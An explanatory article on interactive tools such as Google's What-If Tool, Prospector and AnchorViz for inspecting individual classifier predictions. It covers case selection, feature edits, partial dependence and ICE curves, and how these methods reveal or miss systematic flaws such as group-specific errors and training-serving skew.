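# Interactive tools for inspecting a classifier's individual predictions: how they work and whether they reveal systematic flaws

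## What these tools are and why people inspect single predictions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories using rules learned from past examples. Lenders use classifiers to screen loan applications, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. Interactive inspection tools let a person open a single prediction, see the input values behind it, change some of them, and see how the prediction responds. Developers use these tools mainly for debugging, hoping that a few well-chosen cases will expose a fault that affects many others.

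### Features, scores and thresholds

A binary classifier labels each case positive or negative. It takes each case as a list of features, which are named values such as age, occupation or weekly working hours, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Case *x* gets the positive label when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *s(x)* is its score and *t* is a threshold that someone has to set. The default for *t* is usually 0.5.

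Comparing the model's label for each case with the true label gives four possible outcomes. A positive case is a true positive if the model labelled it positive and a false negative if not. A negative case is a true negative if the model labelled it negative and a false positive if not. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the cases with each outcome, and accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labelled correctly.

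Lowering the threshold turns some false negatives into true positives but also produces more false positives. The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A screening test for cancer, for example, should probably err towards false alarms. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Google's inspection tool of that name, describes a control for this. The user enters a cost ratio *r*, which is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, and the software finds the best threshold for the loaded data. In effect it minimises *r* × FP(*t*) + FN(*t*), where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives at threshold *t*. At the default of *r* = 1, this is the threshold with the highest accuracy.

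A model can have high overall accuracy and still perform badly on one group. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers, 600 of whom repaid (the positive class).

| Borrowers | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 565 | 35 | 15 | 385 | 95.0% |
| 900 salaried | 535 | 5 | 15 | 345 | 97.8% |
| 100 self-employed | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70.0% |

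The model rejects half of the self-employed people who would have repaid, but fewer than one in a hundred of the salaried people who would have. The top row doesn't show this. Another model could have the same top row with its 35 false negatives spread evenly, so that only three or four were self-employed. Even the full confusion matrix therefore doesn't show whether a model has a systematic flaw or makes scattered mistakes. Wexler and colleagues cite a real example, a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that three commercial image classifiers all did worst on darker-skinned women.

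### Starting from groups or from cases

One way to find the lender's problem is to split the data by type of employment and compute a confusion matrix for each part, called a slice. This finds the problem immediately if somebody thinks of employment and the dataset records it. But the number of possible slices grows quickly. Twenty features with five values each give 100 slices on single features and 4,750 on pairs of features, many of which contain very few cases.

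The other way is to open the record of one of the 35 creditworthy borrowers whom the model rejected and look for what led to the rejection. A single case can suggest a way to split the data that nobody had planned to check, but it can't show how common the problem is.

Most tools therefore offer both. In the What-If Tool, one tab (the "Datapoint Editor") lets users open and change single cases, a second shows performance on slices defined by one feature or by two features crossed, and a third charts the distribution of each feature's values. The user still has to choose the slices. Wexler and colleagues report that users asked for a way to automatically find subsets on which a model performs poorly, but this had not yet been built.

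Another reason to look at individual cases is that the reports model builders had before were limited. Slides on the website of the US drug regulator, the FDA, describe the typical report on a predictive model as a list of its top features with their weights. A reader of such a list can't tell how particular values of a feature affect the prediction, and can't test ideas on the model. One remedy is to use only models simple enough to read, but many practitioners believe that this reduces predictive power. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, argue that model builders can avoid this tradeoff by leaving the model unchanged and studying how its outputs respond to its inputs. Tools that work this way, called black-box tools, don't need access to the model's internals, so the same software works for a linear formula and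 a deep neural network.

### The working cycle

The practitioner repeats a cycle of four steps, the first of which is to pick a case. With the lender's model, this might be a self-employed baker who repaid her loan but scored 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

The practitioner then edits the baker's record or makes a comparison, and each of these steps yields a fact about one person. Changing the baker's employment from "self-employed" to "salaried" and leaving everything else the same raises the score to 0.63. The practitioner can also find the most similar borrower the model accepted and note the differences, or run another model on the same baker.

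The third step is to state a hypothesis that covers other borrowers as well as her, such as "the model marks down self-employed applicants whatever their income". It implies something about borrowers the practitioner has not looked at yet, so it can turn out false.

Finally, the practitioner tests whether the pattern holds for other self-employed borrowers by repeating the edit on more of them and comparing the false negatives in the whole group with those among salaried borrowers. If most of the scores barely move, the baker's case was unusual, and the practitioner should pick another.

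Without knowing who repaid, a practitioner can repeat the edit to see how the model responds to employment type. This doesn't show that the response is a mistake, since self-employed borrowers might really default more often. To find that out, the practitioner has to count the model's errors, which requires true labels.

None of this strictly needs special software. Wexler (2018), in the launch post *The What-If Tool*, noted that people usually answered what-if questions by writing one-off code for a particular model, which is slow and excludes anyone who doesn't program. With the tools, an edit takes seconds, so people can ask about many cases, including ones where they expect to find nothing.

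### ModelTracker, Prospector and the What-If Tool

Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) observed that debugging forced model builders to make a "disruptive cognitive switch" from building the model to analysing its errors. Their program, *ModelTracker*, developed at Microsoft, combined the contents of many summary statistics and graphs in one interactive display that also showed performance on each example, so that a builder could go straight from the overall picture to an error. It also drew attention to similar cases that the model had classified differently. Like any display of errors, it requires cases with known true labels.

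*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) followed a year later with Prospector, a tool that also let data scientists experiment on the model. They could change the feature values of one case and see how the prediction changed, or view a feature's average effect over the whole dataset (its partial dependence). Krause, Perer and Ng evaluated it in a case study with a team that was improving models for detecting the onset of diabetes from electronic medical records. Prospector needs only a model that it can query and a set of cases. Wexler and colleagues see its main restriction as its reliance on the features being independent of one another, which features of real people seldom are.

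PAIR, a Google initiative on people and AI, released the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018 as part of TensorBoard, the visual front end of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. According to the team's 2019 paper, the tool differed from the earlier ModelTracker by emphasizing hypothetical changes, groups defined by several features at once and measures of fairness. It also runs on its own, so it works with other people's systems.

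The team first had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind as users. Over 15 months of studies, it tried the software with four teams and eight individuals inside Google, then with five novices who brought their own data, and then at a public workshop at Harvard with more than 70 participants. The team learned that users needed to have a trained model and a dataset already, and few activists do. It ended up designing for computer science students, data scientists, product managers and machine-learning practitioners, a narrower audience than the phrase "code-free" in the title of the launch post suggests.

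### What the What-If Tool needs, and whether anyone still maintains it

The What-If Tool can run inside TensorBoard or in a notebook, an interactive document for running Python code. In TensorBoard, the model has to run on TensorFlow Serving, a program that answers prediction requests, and the data must be in TensorFlow's TFRecord file format, according to TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*. In a notebook, according to PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tool works with any model that Python can call, whether it does binary classification, multiclass classification or regression (predicting a number).

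All the data has to fit in a web browser's memory, which keeps sensitive records off remote servers but limits how much data users can load. Wexler and colleagues put the limit on an ordinary laptop at about 100,000 cases for tables with 10 to 100 features, and about 2,000 for small images of 78 by 64 pixels. Wexler (2021) has since announced, in *WIT 1.8.0 launched*, a tenfold increase for tables, to "hundreds of thousands" of simple cases. PAIR now promises only a few hundred images, depending on their size. Most tabular test sets fit within these limits. The image limit is more of a problem, because a group that makes up 1% of the data would contribute 20 pictures to a sample of 2,000, and perhaps three or four to a sample of a few hundred.

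Development of the What-If Tool has nearly stopped. In November 2026 the newest version of the notebook package, PAIR's *witwidget*, was still 1.8.1, which RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* dates to 12 October 2021. A few code changes followed, the last in September 2024 according to Ecosyste.ms' *pair-code/what-if-tool*, whose record runs to May 2025. On the official discussion channel, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, a Google developer told a user in November 2022 that there were "no plans to add new features such as this", and the latest thread is from October 2023. In release notes from around version 2.13, TensorBoard's developers call the What-If Tool plugin "unsupported" and say they now redirect its users to the "supported" Learning Interpretability Tool because the old plugin caused compatibility errors.

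That successor, LIT, began as a tool for language models. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* presented it as building on the lessons of the What-If Tool. LIT now also handles images and tables, and the code repository of PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes it as a research project "under active development by a small team". Like the What-If Tool, it lets users edit cases by hand, examine slices of the data, and compare two models or two cases side by side.

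But the makers' advice is inconsistent. The project website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, calls the support for tables and images "preliminary" and sends people with general-purpose models back to the What-If Tool. In 2026, someone with a classifier of tabular data therefore has to choose between the What-If Tool, which is finished but no longer updated and may well need older versions of its libraries, and the Learning Interpretability Tool, which is maintained but treats tables as secondary. TensorBoard's redirect looks like the better guide to which tool Google will fix when something breaks.

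### The Census example

The standard demonstration of the What-If Tool uses a public dataset drawn from the US Census, which the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes. Each case is a person, with features such as age, education, occupation, hours worked per week and capital gain (profit from selling assets). The task is to predict whether the person earns at least $50,000 a year. Researchers often use the dataset to study fairness. TensorFlow's guide links to the data and a trained model, so anyone can try the tool on them.

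Wexler and colleagues trained two models on this task, a neural network with several layers and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. They loaded 500 test cases, 339 men and 161 women, and left both thresholds at 0.5. Both models were more accurate for women than for men, but this does not show that they served women better, because only 11.2% of the women in the sample were high earners, against 28.6% of the men. A rule that labelled everyone a low earner would be right for 88.8% of the women and 71.4% of the men. The sample also included only 18 high-earning women, so any figure for how often a model overlooks them rests on those 18 cases.

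The two models roughly agree on most of the 500 people. Wexler and colleagues picked out one person, labelled D, on whom the models disagree. This person reported a capital gain of $3,411. The linear model predicts a high income, while the neural network gives a score of only 0.336 and so predicts a low one. To find out why, the researchers examined capital gain, which is zero for 90% of the people in the data and runs up to 100,000 for a few.

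## Choosing which cases to look at

When the What-If Tool compares two models, it shows a scatterplot by default. Each dot is a person, with the neural network's score on the horizontal axis and the linear model's on the vertical. People who get similar scores from both models lie near the diagonal, so Person D, who lies above it, is easy to spot. A practitioner with only one model needs another way to pick a few cases out of hundreds or thousands, and every method makes some flaws easier to find and others harder.

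### Laying out the cases

The tool's Datapoint Editor draws every loaded case as a circle, or as a thumbnail if the cases are images. Users can choose any feature or model result to sort the cases into bins, spread them along two axes, or colour and label them. Wexler and colleagues put the true label on one axis and the predicted label on the other, which gives a confusion matrix whose cells hold the individual cases. With the lender's model, the 35 creditworthy borrowers it rejected would appear in one cell, and the practitioner could open any of their records.

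Binning cases by a feature and colouring them by correctness shows where errors are concentrated. If the practitioner bins the lender's data by employment, 30 of the 100 self-employed circles are coloured as errors, compared with 20 of the 900 salaried ones. But bins can also hide differences between the cases inside them. By default, the tool divides a numeric feature into ten bins of equal width. For capital gain in the Census data, each bin covers about $10,000, so D's gain of $3,411 falls in the same bin as the many zeros.

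Amershi and colleagues' layout for ModelTracker doesn't depend on choosing a feature. It draws each labelled case as a small box, places the boxes from left to right by score, and colours them by true label. Counting the boxes of each colour on either side of the threshold gives the confusion matrix, and users can see what a different threshold would change. The most confident errors stand out as boxes of the wrong colour at the two ends. The layout doesn't show what the errors have in common, though, because two cases with the same score may differ in every other way.

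### What each selection rule favours and hides

Practitioners without true labels often start with cases near the decision threshold, where a small change in the score would change the predicted label. *MetaSel* (2025) describes selection rules of this kind as among the most effective and widely used ways to find errors from a model's outputs alone. The errors they find tend to be borderline cases, which people may also find hard to judge and which may have no common cause.

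If the true labels are known, the practitioner can start with the errors the model made most confidently. Confidence is the score of the predicted label, so a positive-class score of 0.05 means 95% confidence in a negative. High-confidence errors are more likely than others to come from something the model has learned wrongly, but some are labeling mistakes and others are due to chance. Among 200 cases with 90% confidence, about 20 errors are expected even if the model's scores are exactly right. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore proposes searching for errors that are more frequent than the confidence implies. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) measures this with the "standardized discovery ratio", the number of errors found divided by the number expected. Forty errors in those 200 cases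 would give a ratio of 2.

Reading cases near the threshold also misses those unlike anything in the training data, on which a model can be confident and wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, show this on a toy dataset shaped like two crescents. Ranking cases by ambiguity gave low priority to errors far from the boundary between the classes, while ranking by atypicality gave low priority to errors close to it. Their combined rule compares each new case with its nearest neighbours in each class of the training data. It prioritises cases that fit the predicted class badly or fit another class about as well. In 18 tests on images and text against 23 other rules, it was the best at ranking errors early in 14 and second best in the other four. The rule needs the network's internal activations as well as the training data, so a black-box tool can't run it.

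### How many cases to read

Reading at random avoids these blind spots but takes a lot of reading. The figures that follow are the author's own arithmetic, not results from a study. If a flaw affects a share *p* of all cases and a practitioner reads *n* cases at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a flaw affects 1% of cases, someone who reads 30 cases chosen at random has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 cases. One odd case rarely suggests a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least three times takes about 630 cases.

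Reading only errors is much quicker. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data and the model is wrong on half of it, while the overall error rate is 10%. The group's errors are then 1% of all cases but a tenth of all errors, so 30 errors contain three of them on average. The chance of at least three is only about 59%, and raising it to 95% takes 61 errors. The practitioner reads a tenth as many cases, but someone still has to label about 610 cases to find those 61 errors. The practitioner also has to know the group's size to recognize that three errors out of 30 is five times what one would expect from 2% of the data, and reading only errors doesn't reveal that size.

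All of this assumes that the practitioner picks cases at random, either from all cases or from all errors. A practitioner who reads only cases near the threshold will never find a flaw that produces only confident errors.

### Unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost's distinction between "known unknowns", which are errors made with low confidence, and "unknown unknowns", which are errors made with high confidence. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in those pictures, so the classifier may ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will confidently label a white dog as a cat.

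If a labelled test set contains white dogs, sorting its errors by confidence finds them at once. But a test set from the same source as the training data may not contain any. In new data without labels, a white dog gets a score similar to that of a correctly classified cat, so the score doesn't draw attention to it. Colouring by correctness doesn't help either, because it requires labels.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' search relies on such errors being clustered. It groups the confident predictions by their features and confidence, and has a person check one case from each group. It then returns more often to groups where checks have found errors, but still tries the others occasionally. This can work only if the data has features that distinguish the white dogs. Otherwise, as the researchers acknowledge, no method would beat blind search.

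### The AnchorViz experiment

Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018) designed AnchorViz to make more use of what people know about the subject. Attenberg and colleagues had already asked crowd workers to find cases that a model would get wrong. The workers found more unknown unknowns than stratified random sampling did, but thinking of such cases from memory is hard. With AnchorViz, people only have to notice a case that looks out of place.

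The user drags an example, such as a restaurant menu, to the edge of a circle, where it becomes an "anchor". Other web pages move towards the anchors whose wording they resemble. The position of page *i* is an average of the anchors' positions *V*ₖ, weighted by its similarity *s*ₖ(*i*) to each:

position(*i*) = Σₖ *s*ₖ(*i*) *V*ₖ / Σₖ *s*ₖ(*i*)

With two anchors, a page with similarity 0.6 to the menu anchor and 0.2 to the catering anchor lies three quarters of the way from catering to menus. A page with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 lies at the same point, so the display doesn't distinguish strong resemblance from weak. Colour shows the predicted label. For someone building a recipe classifier, a page that appears among the menus but is coloured as a recipe is worth opening, because it may be a misclassified menu.

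Chen and colleagues tried this on a classifier of cooking pages that they had deliberately weakened by removing 25 of its 37 features and most of the words in the rest. It classified all 309 training pages correctly but only 75.8% of test pages. Sixteen people from a large software company, five of them with doctorates in fields related to machine learning, each had 20 minutes to find varied pages on which they disagreed with the classifier. They searched 3,691 unlabelled pages, and the classifier was wrong on 25.5% of them.

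The participants found 41 errors each on average, though the number varied widely. All but one had a higher share of errors among their pages than the researchers got by sampling at random or near the threshold. Errors made up 47.8% of the near-threshold sample. The gap was wider for what the researchers call "feature blindness" errors, which the classifier still makes after retraining on the same page because it has no feature for what matters. These errors made up 24% of the whole collection but only 8.7% of the near-threshold sample.

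The comparison favours the participants, who could read a page before deciding to label it, while the sampling rules had to pick pages unread. The retraining test is probably also biased against near-threshold sampling, since one extra label can more easily push a score of 0.48 over the threshold than a score of 0.05. A fairer measure, which leaves out the participants' reading, is how often a page was an error if its predicted label differed from that of the anchors around it. For 12 of the 16 participants, such pages were errors more often than the 25.5% expected by chance, but they made up only 13% of all the errors. When the researchers added the chosen pages to the training data, only three participants' choices improved test accuracy more than random samples did.

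But the participants could also describe patterns in the errors. One saw that the classifier had missed a page listing many recipes and suspected that it generally missed such pages. He made an anchor to look at similar pages and concluded that recipe lists and instructional pages were the two main kinds of false negative. The study counted the errors people found but did not score explanations like his.

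It also did not compare AnchorViz with another tool. A longer article, also titled *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), did. Fourteen people each built two text classifiers from scratch, one with AnchorViz and one with a tool that offered the case nearest the threshold or a keyword search. With AnchorViz, they reached about the same accuracy using fewer labels, 25 instead of 36 on one topic and 27 instead of 48 on the other. The sample was too small to test for significance. This version of AnchorViz displayed only the 100 cases nearest the threshold, so the result supports combining the two approaches more than replacing one with the other.

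### Many errors or many kinds of error

Most comparisons of selection rules count errors, but a practitioner learns less from sixty errors with one cause than from ten errors with five causes. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) therefore also counts kinds of error, defined by the true and the predicted label, such as a handwritten 7 read as a 1. For a binary classifier, this definition gives only two kinds, false positives and false negatives.

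Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, use a finer measure, which groups errors into clusters of similar cases and treats each cluster as one fault. They compared 15 rules for picking 50, 100, 150 or 200 cases. To check whether each cluster could be treated as one fault, they retrained models on most of the errors in one cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by 67 to 87 points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

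The table shows results for four of the rules on two of the datasets, averaged over the models and the four sample sizes (125 cases on average). DeepGini picks the cases with the least decisive scores, which are those nearest 0.5 when there are two labels. DSA picks cases whose internal activations lie close to training cases of another class. DAT mixes uncertain cases with randomly chosen ones that look unlike the training data.

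| Rule | Film reviews: errors | Film reviews: clusters | Digits: errors | Digits: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| DeepGini | 63.6 | 2.7 | 60.8 | 9.7 |
| DSA | 120.5 | 2.2 | 61.2 | 10.7 |
| DAT | 33.1 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

On handwritten digits, DeepGini found far more errors than random selection and far more kinds of error. On film reviews, it found three times as many errors but no more kinds. Nearly every review that DSA picked was an error, but these errors fell into only about two clusters. Larger samples didn't help DeepGini find more variety than random selection. With samples of 500 to 1,000 reviews for one of the models, DeepGini found an average of 356 errors in 2.3 clusters, while random selection found 109 in 2.8. DAT found the most clusters among the reviews but the fewest among the digits, so a practitioner can't know in advance which rule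 will give the most variety. Small differences deserve little trust because some of the published figures cannot be right, such as the average of 4.25 clusters among 0.25 errors that the study reports for one malware detector.

Random selection was clearly better for estimating how common errors are. Across the 22 classification tests, accuracy on the randomly chosen cases was within 2 percentage points of the model's true accuracy on average. The estimate was off by 36 points with DeepGini and 73 with DSA, because both are designed to select errors. Practitioners who use such rules to look for flaws therefore need a separate random sample to estimate how often the model fails.

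## Changing one feature and watching the prediction

Once a practitioner has picked a case, the quickest experiment is to change one feature and rerun the model. Person D from the Census data, on whom the two models disagreed, is a good example because the capital gain of $3,411 is an obvious possible cause.

### Editing Person D

Clicking on D in the What-If Tool's Datapoint Editor opens a panel with D's feature values and both models' scores. The user overwrites a value and reruns the models, and the panel shows the new scores with the size and direction of each change. Wexler and colleagues replaced D's capital gain of 3,411 with 20,000 and changed nothing else. The neural network's score rose from 0.336 to 0.991, so its prediction changed from a low income to a high one. The linear model predicted a high income before and after the edit.

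The two versions of D differ only in capital gain, so that change alone accounts for the rise of 0.655. Comparing two real people usually wouldn't isolate the effect of one feature, because they tend to differ in many. The same edit might produce a larger or smaller rise for someone with a different age or occupation.

Two values of capital gain aren't enough to show that the network's score climbs steadily with it. One reason for doubt is that D's nearest counterfactual, the most similar person whom the network labelled a high earner, had no capital gain at all. The next step is to try more values.

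### Individual curves and partial dependence

Trying many values of one feature on one case gives an individual curve. For case *i* and feature *f*, the curve is

*c*ᵢ(*v*) = *s*(*x*ᵢ with feature *f* set to *v*)

where *s* is the model's score and every other feature keeps its original value. D's curve for capital gain passes through 0.336 at *v* = 3,411 and 0.991 at *v* = 20,000.

The What-If Tool draws such curves on request. For a numeric feature, it computes the score at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data and joins the scores with a line. For a categorical feature, it draws a column for each of the most common values. A horizontal line marks the threshold. If the user has loaded two models, the chart shows both.

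These charts show why the two models disagree about D. The linear model's score can only rise as capital gain rises. The neural network gives lower scores to people with a small capital gain than to people with none or a large one, and D's $3,411 falls in this dip. This suggests that the network may give a lower score to anyone who reports a small gain. Testing this hypothesis would take more than the 500 loaded cases, since only about a tenth of people in the data have any capital gain.

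Averaging the individual curves over all *N* cases gives the feature's partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001:

PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*v*)

Perer, in *Data-Driven Healthcare*, illustrates the calculation with eight imaginary patients. He sets the body mass index of all eight to 30, leaves their other features unchanged and runs the model on each. The model labels seven as sick, so the curve's height at 30 is 7/8. Repeating this at 15, 20, 25 and 35 gives the rest of the curve. Perer averages labels to keep the example simple, but the tools average scores.

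### How an average can hide the curves behind it

Suppose the lender's model gives four borrowers these scores when a practitioner varies their weekly working hours. The numbers are invented.

| Borrower | 20 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First salaried | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Second salaried | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| First self-employed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second self-employed | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
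| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average is perfectly flat, although working hours can change the decision for each of the four. *Now You See Me* (2020), a post by Yelp's engineers, warns that a flat average can lead readers to conclude wrongly that a feature contributes nothing.

Opposite effects cancel exactly only when the groups are similar in size, and systematic flaws often affect small groups. If 90% of the borrowers were salaried and 10% self-employed, as in the lender's full dataset, the average score would rise by 0.28 between 20 and 60 hours. The chart would look sensible, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the model treats one borrower in ten the opposite way.

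*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), by Goldstein and colleagues, addresses this by plotting all the individual curves together in an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The paper also offers a centred version, which subtracts from each curve its own value at a chosen point so that curves with different starting levels are easier to compare. Centred at 20 hours, the four curves above all start at zero and end at +0.40, +0.30, −0.40 and −0.30. A third version plots the slope of each curve, which shows where the curves stop being parallel.

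With thousands of cases, the lines cover one another. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) therefore groups curves of similar shape and searches for a rule that describes the cases in each group. In a model of bicycle hire, for example, such a rule might show that warm weather raises demand at weekends but matters less on weekdays. Practitioners can then test the model on the cases the rule describes. *PDPilot*, a tool for computational notebooks, also groups the curves, and it ranks and filters the charts so that users don't have to read them all when a model has many features. Its designers studied seven practitioners using it.

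### Prospector's coloured bars

Prospector turns the individual curve into a slider. Each feature of the selected patient appears as a horizontal bar, with a circular label at the patient's own value. The colour at each position shows the risk that the model would predict if the patient had that value instead, so the user can see the effect of changing any one feature before changing it. Dragging a label updates the prediction immediately. If the software has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out, and the slider snaps back to the last possible value.

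Medical records can have too many features to scan in this way, so Krause and colleagues let users sort the bars. Users can put the features with the greatest "local importance" for this patient first, or they can sort by "impactful changes", which also adds a white label to each bar at the value the software suggests trying.

IBM's *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models*, a patent by Prospector's three designers, gives the formula behind both. The aim is to find the smallest change in a value that produces the largest change in predicted risk. For a patient whose own value is *v*₀, the software looks for the value *v* that maximises

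|*c*(*v*) − *c*(*v*₀)| × exp(−(*v* − *v*₀)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

where σ is the feature's standard deviation across all patients. The first factor is the change in the score. The exponential is a weight that falls from 1 towards 0 as *v* moves away from the patient's own value. Here is an invented example, for a patient with a glucose level of 160, a predicted risk of 0.95 and σ = 30. The last column leaves out the constant σ√(2π), which doesn't affect which value wins.

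| New glucose level | Predicted risk | Change in risk | Weight | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 130 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 85 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The software would suggest 130. A level of 85 would lower the risk further, but it is so far from the patient's own level that it gets almost no weight. The patent replaces the absolute difference with a signed one to search only for changes that lower the risk, or only for those that raise it.

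The constant does matter when the software compares features, because σ depends on the unit of measurement. Recording height in metres instead of centimetres would divide σ by 100 and so multiply the importance of height by 100, even with the same model and patients. The formula as printed in the patent ranks features fairly only if they are first put on a common scale.

A suggested change also isn't medical advice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against using partial dependence to answer questions about cause and effect, and the same warning applies to a single edit. Britton recalls a study of pneumonia in which a model learned from hospital data that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients did better because doctors knew this and treated them aggressively. In a tool like Prospector, adding asthma to a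 patient's record would lower the predicted risk from such a model. This would be wrong as a prediction of what asthma does to people, but it would be a very good way to find the flaw in the model, because any doctor who saw it would object.

Every bar also assumes that one feature can change while the others stay the same. But when patients lose weight, their glucose level often falls too. In an example from Perer's slides, an imaginary patient's body mass index goes from 22 to 20 and glucose from 160 to 140, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.45. Changing both together is more realistic, but the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from each change.

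Wexler and colleagues' criticism of Prospector on this point applies to the What-If Tool too, since its curves also vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, make the same criticism of both tools. Their own tool avoids the problem by accepting only generalized additive models, which have the form

*y* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

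Each *f* is a curve for one feature, and the model predicts by adding up the curves' values. The charts therefore show the whole model, and changing a feature from one given value to another changes the sum by the same amount for everybody. Gamut only works with models of this form, so it can't be used to inspect an existing neural network.

### The diabetes study and the dip at average glucose

According to Perer, five data scientists used Prospector for four months in Krause and colleagues' diabetes study of 4,000 patients. Perer describes the results as "stories of visualization-driven insights". Such stories can show that experienced people found something useful in their own models, but not how many problems the team missed or how often it drew a wrong conclusion. Measuring those would require a comparison group or a known list of flaws.

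One discovery made with Prospector shows how a partial dependence curve can lead analysts to a cause. The analysts expected predicted risk to rise with glucose. It did over most of the range, but the curve dipped around the average glucose level. Taken at face value, the dip meant that a patient with average glucose was at lower risk than one with slightly less.

The histogram that Prospector draws below the curve showed that most patients had exactly the average value. These patients had no recorded glucose test, so the average had been filled in for the missing result. The filled-in number carried no information about whether they had diabetes, so the model had learned to associate that exact value with low risk. It then gave the same low risk to patients whose glucose really was average.

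The analysts spotted the problem from the valley and used the histogram to find its cause. Without the histogram, they might have invented a medical explanation. A common repair is to add a feature that records whether the test took place, so that the model can treat a measured average differently from a missing result. Other researchers have planted missing-value flaws of this kind to test how reliably data scientists notice them.

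### A feature that never reached the model

The clearest success that Wexler and colleagues report came from a flat curve. A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how different features affected a regression model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 randomly chosen test cases, edited some by hand, and then looked at the individual curves.

For one feature, the curve was flat in every case the researcher opened, even though the feature should have had a large effect. The researcher guessed that the model was not using it, read through the code, and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model when it made predictions. The bug had been there for some time, and nobody had noticed it with other methods.

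Engineers call this kind of fault training-serving skew, meaning that the model's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. It was close to an ideal target for case-by-case inspection because it affected every case, so any handful of cases was enough to reveal it. If the feature had been missing from only 1% of cases, almost every curve would have looked normal. The researcher also firmly expected the feature to matter. Someone without that expectation could have taken the flat line to mean that the feature had no bearing on the real outcome.

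The flat curves were only a clue, and reading the code settled the question. A model may ignore a feature because it learned that the feature is useless, or it may only appear to ignore it for one of the reasons below.

### What ten points can miss

Capital gain in the Census data runs from 0 to about 100,000. Ten evenly spaced points fall at 0, 11,111, 22,222 and so on. The dip that explains Person D's low score could fit between the first two points. If the network's scores at those points were both high, the chart would connect them with a straight line and the dip wouldn't appear.

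The What-If Tool lets users set the range by hand. With a range of 0 to 10,000, the points are about 1,111 apart, and the fourth, at 3,333, is close to D's value. But users have to suspect that something happens there to choose that range. It is a good habit to zoom in around the case's value and check that the curve matches the model's actual score for the case.

Other tools space the points according to the data. Britton places them at quantiles, so that each step covers the same number of cases, and Yelp's "partial dependence at quantiles" plot does the same. This avoids putting most of the points in a range with few cases. Yelp's example is a model of restaurant waiting times. If only a few restaurants were open in extreme cold, there is little reason to trust the curve at those temperatures.

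Quantiles would not help with the Census example, however, because 90% of people have a capital gain of zero. Nearly all of ten quantile points would also be zero, and the chart would show even less than before. For a feature like this, the quantiles have to come from the non-zero values only.

IBM's patent describes the most thorough option, trying every value that occurs in the data. This always includes a filled-in average like the one in the glucose example, which ten evenly spaced points could easily miss. For 4,000 patients with 50 features and 20 values per feature, the model has to run four million times. But checking one feature of one patient takes only 20 runs, so there is little reason to try fewer values when inspecting a single case.

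### Interactions and duplicated features

Changing one feature at a time can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a lender records both annual and monthly income, and the model gives a score of 0.8 if either is high and 0.4 if both are low. For an applicant with a high income, lowering the annual figure alone leaves the score at 0.8, and so does lowering the monthly figure alone. Both curves are flat even though the score depends only on income. The score drops to 0.4 only when both figures are lowered together.

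Changing one feature can miss discrimination. Wexler and colleagues suggest asking whether a woman would have got a loan if she were a man. If the score doesn't move when the practitioner changes her sex, that suggests only that the model isn't using that field directly. It may still be using her occupation or working hours as a stand-in for sex, and so treating men and women differently.

When two features don't interact, changing both has the same effect as adding up the two separate changes. In the income example, the separate changes add up to zero but the joint change is −0.4, so the features interact. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) builds a statistical test on this comparison, using partial dependence curves shifted so that each averages zero. If features *j* and *k* don't interact, then

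PD*ⱼₖ*(*v*, *w*) = PD*ⱼ*(*v*) + PD*ₖ*(*w*)

and a large gap between the two sides is evidence of an interaction. The test works on averages, so it points to pairs of features worth editing together but doesn't say what happens to a particular case.

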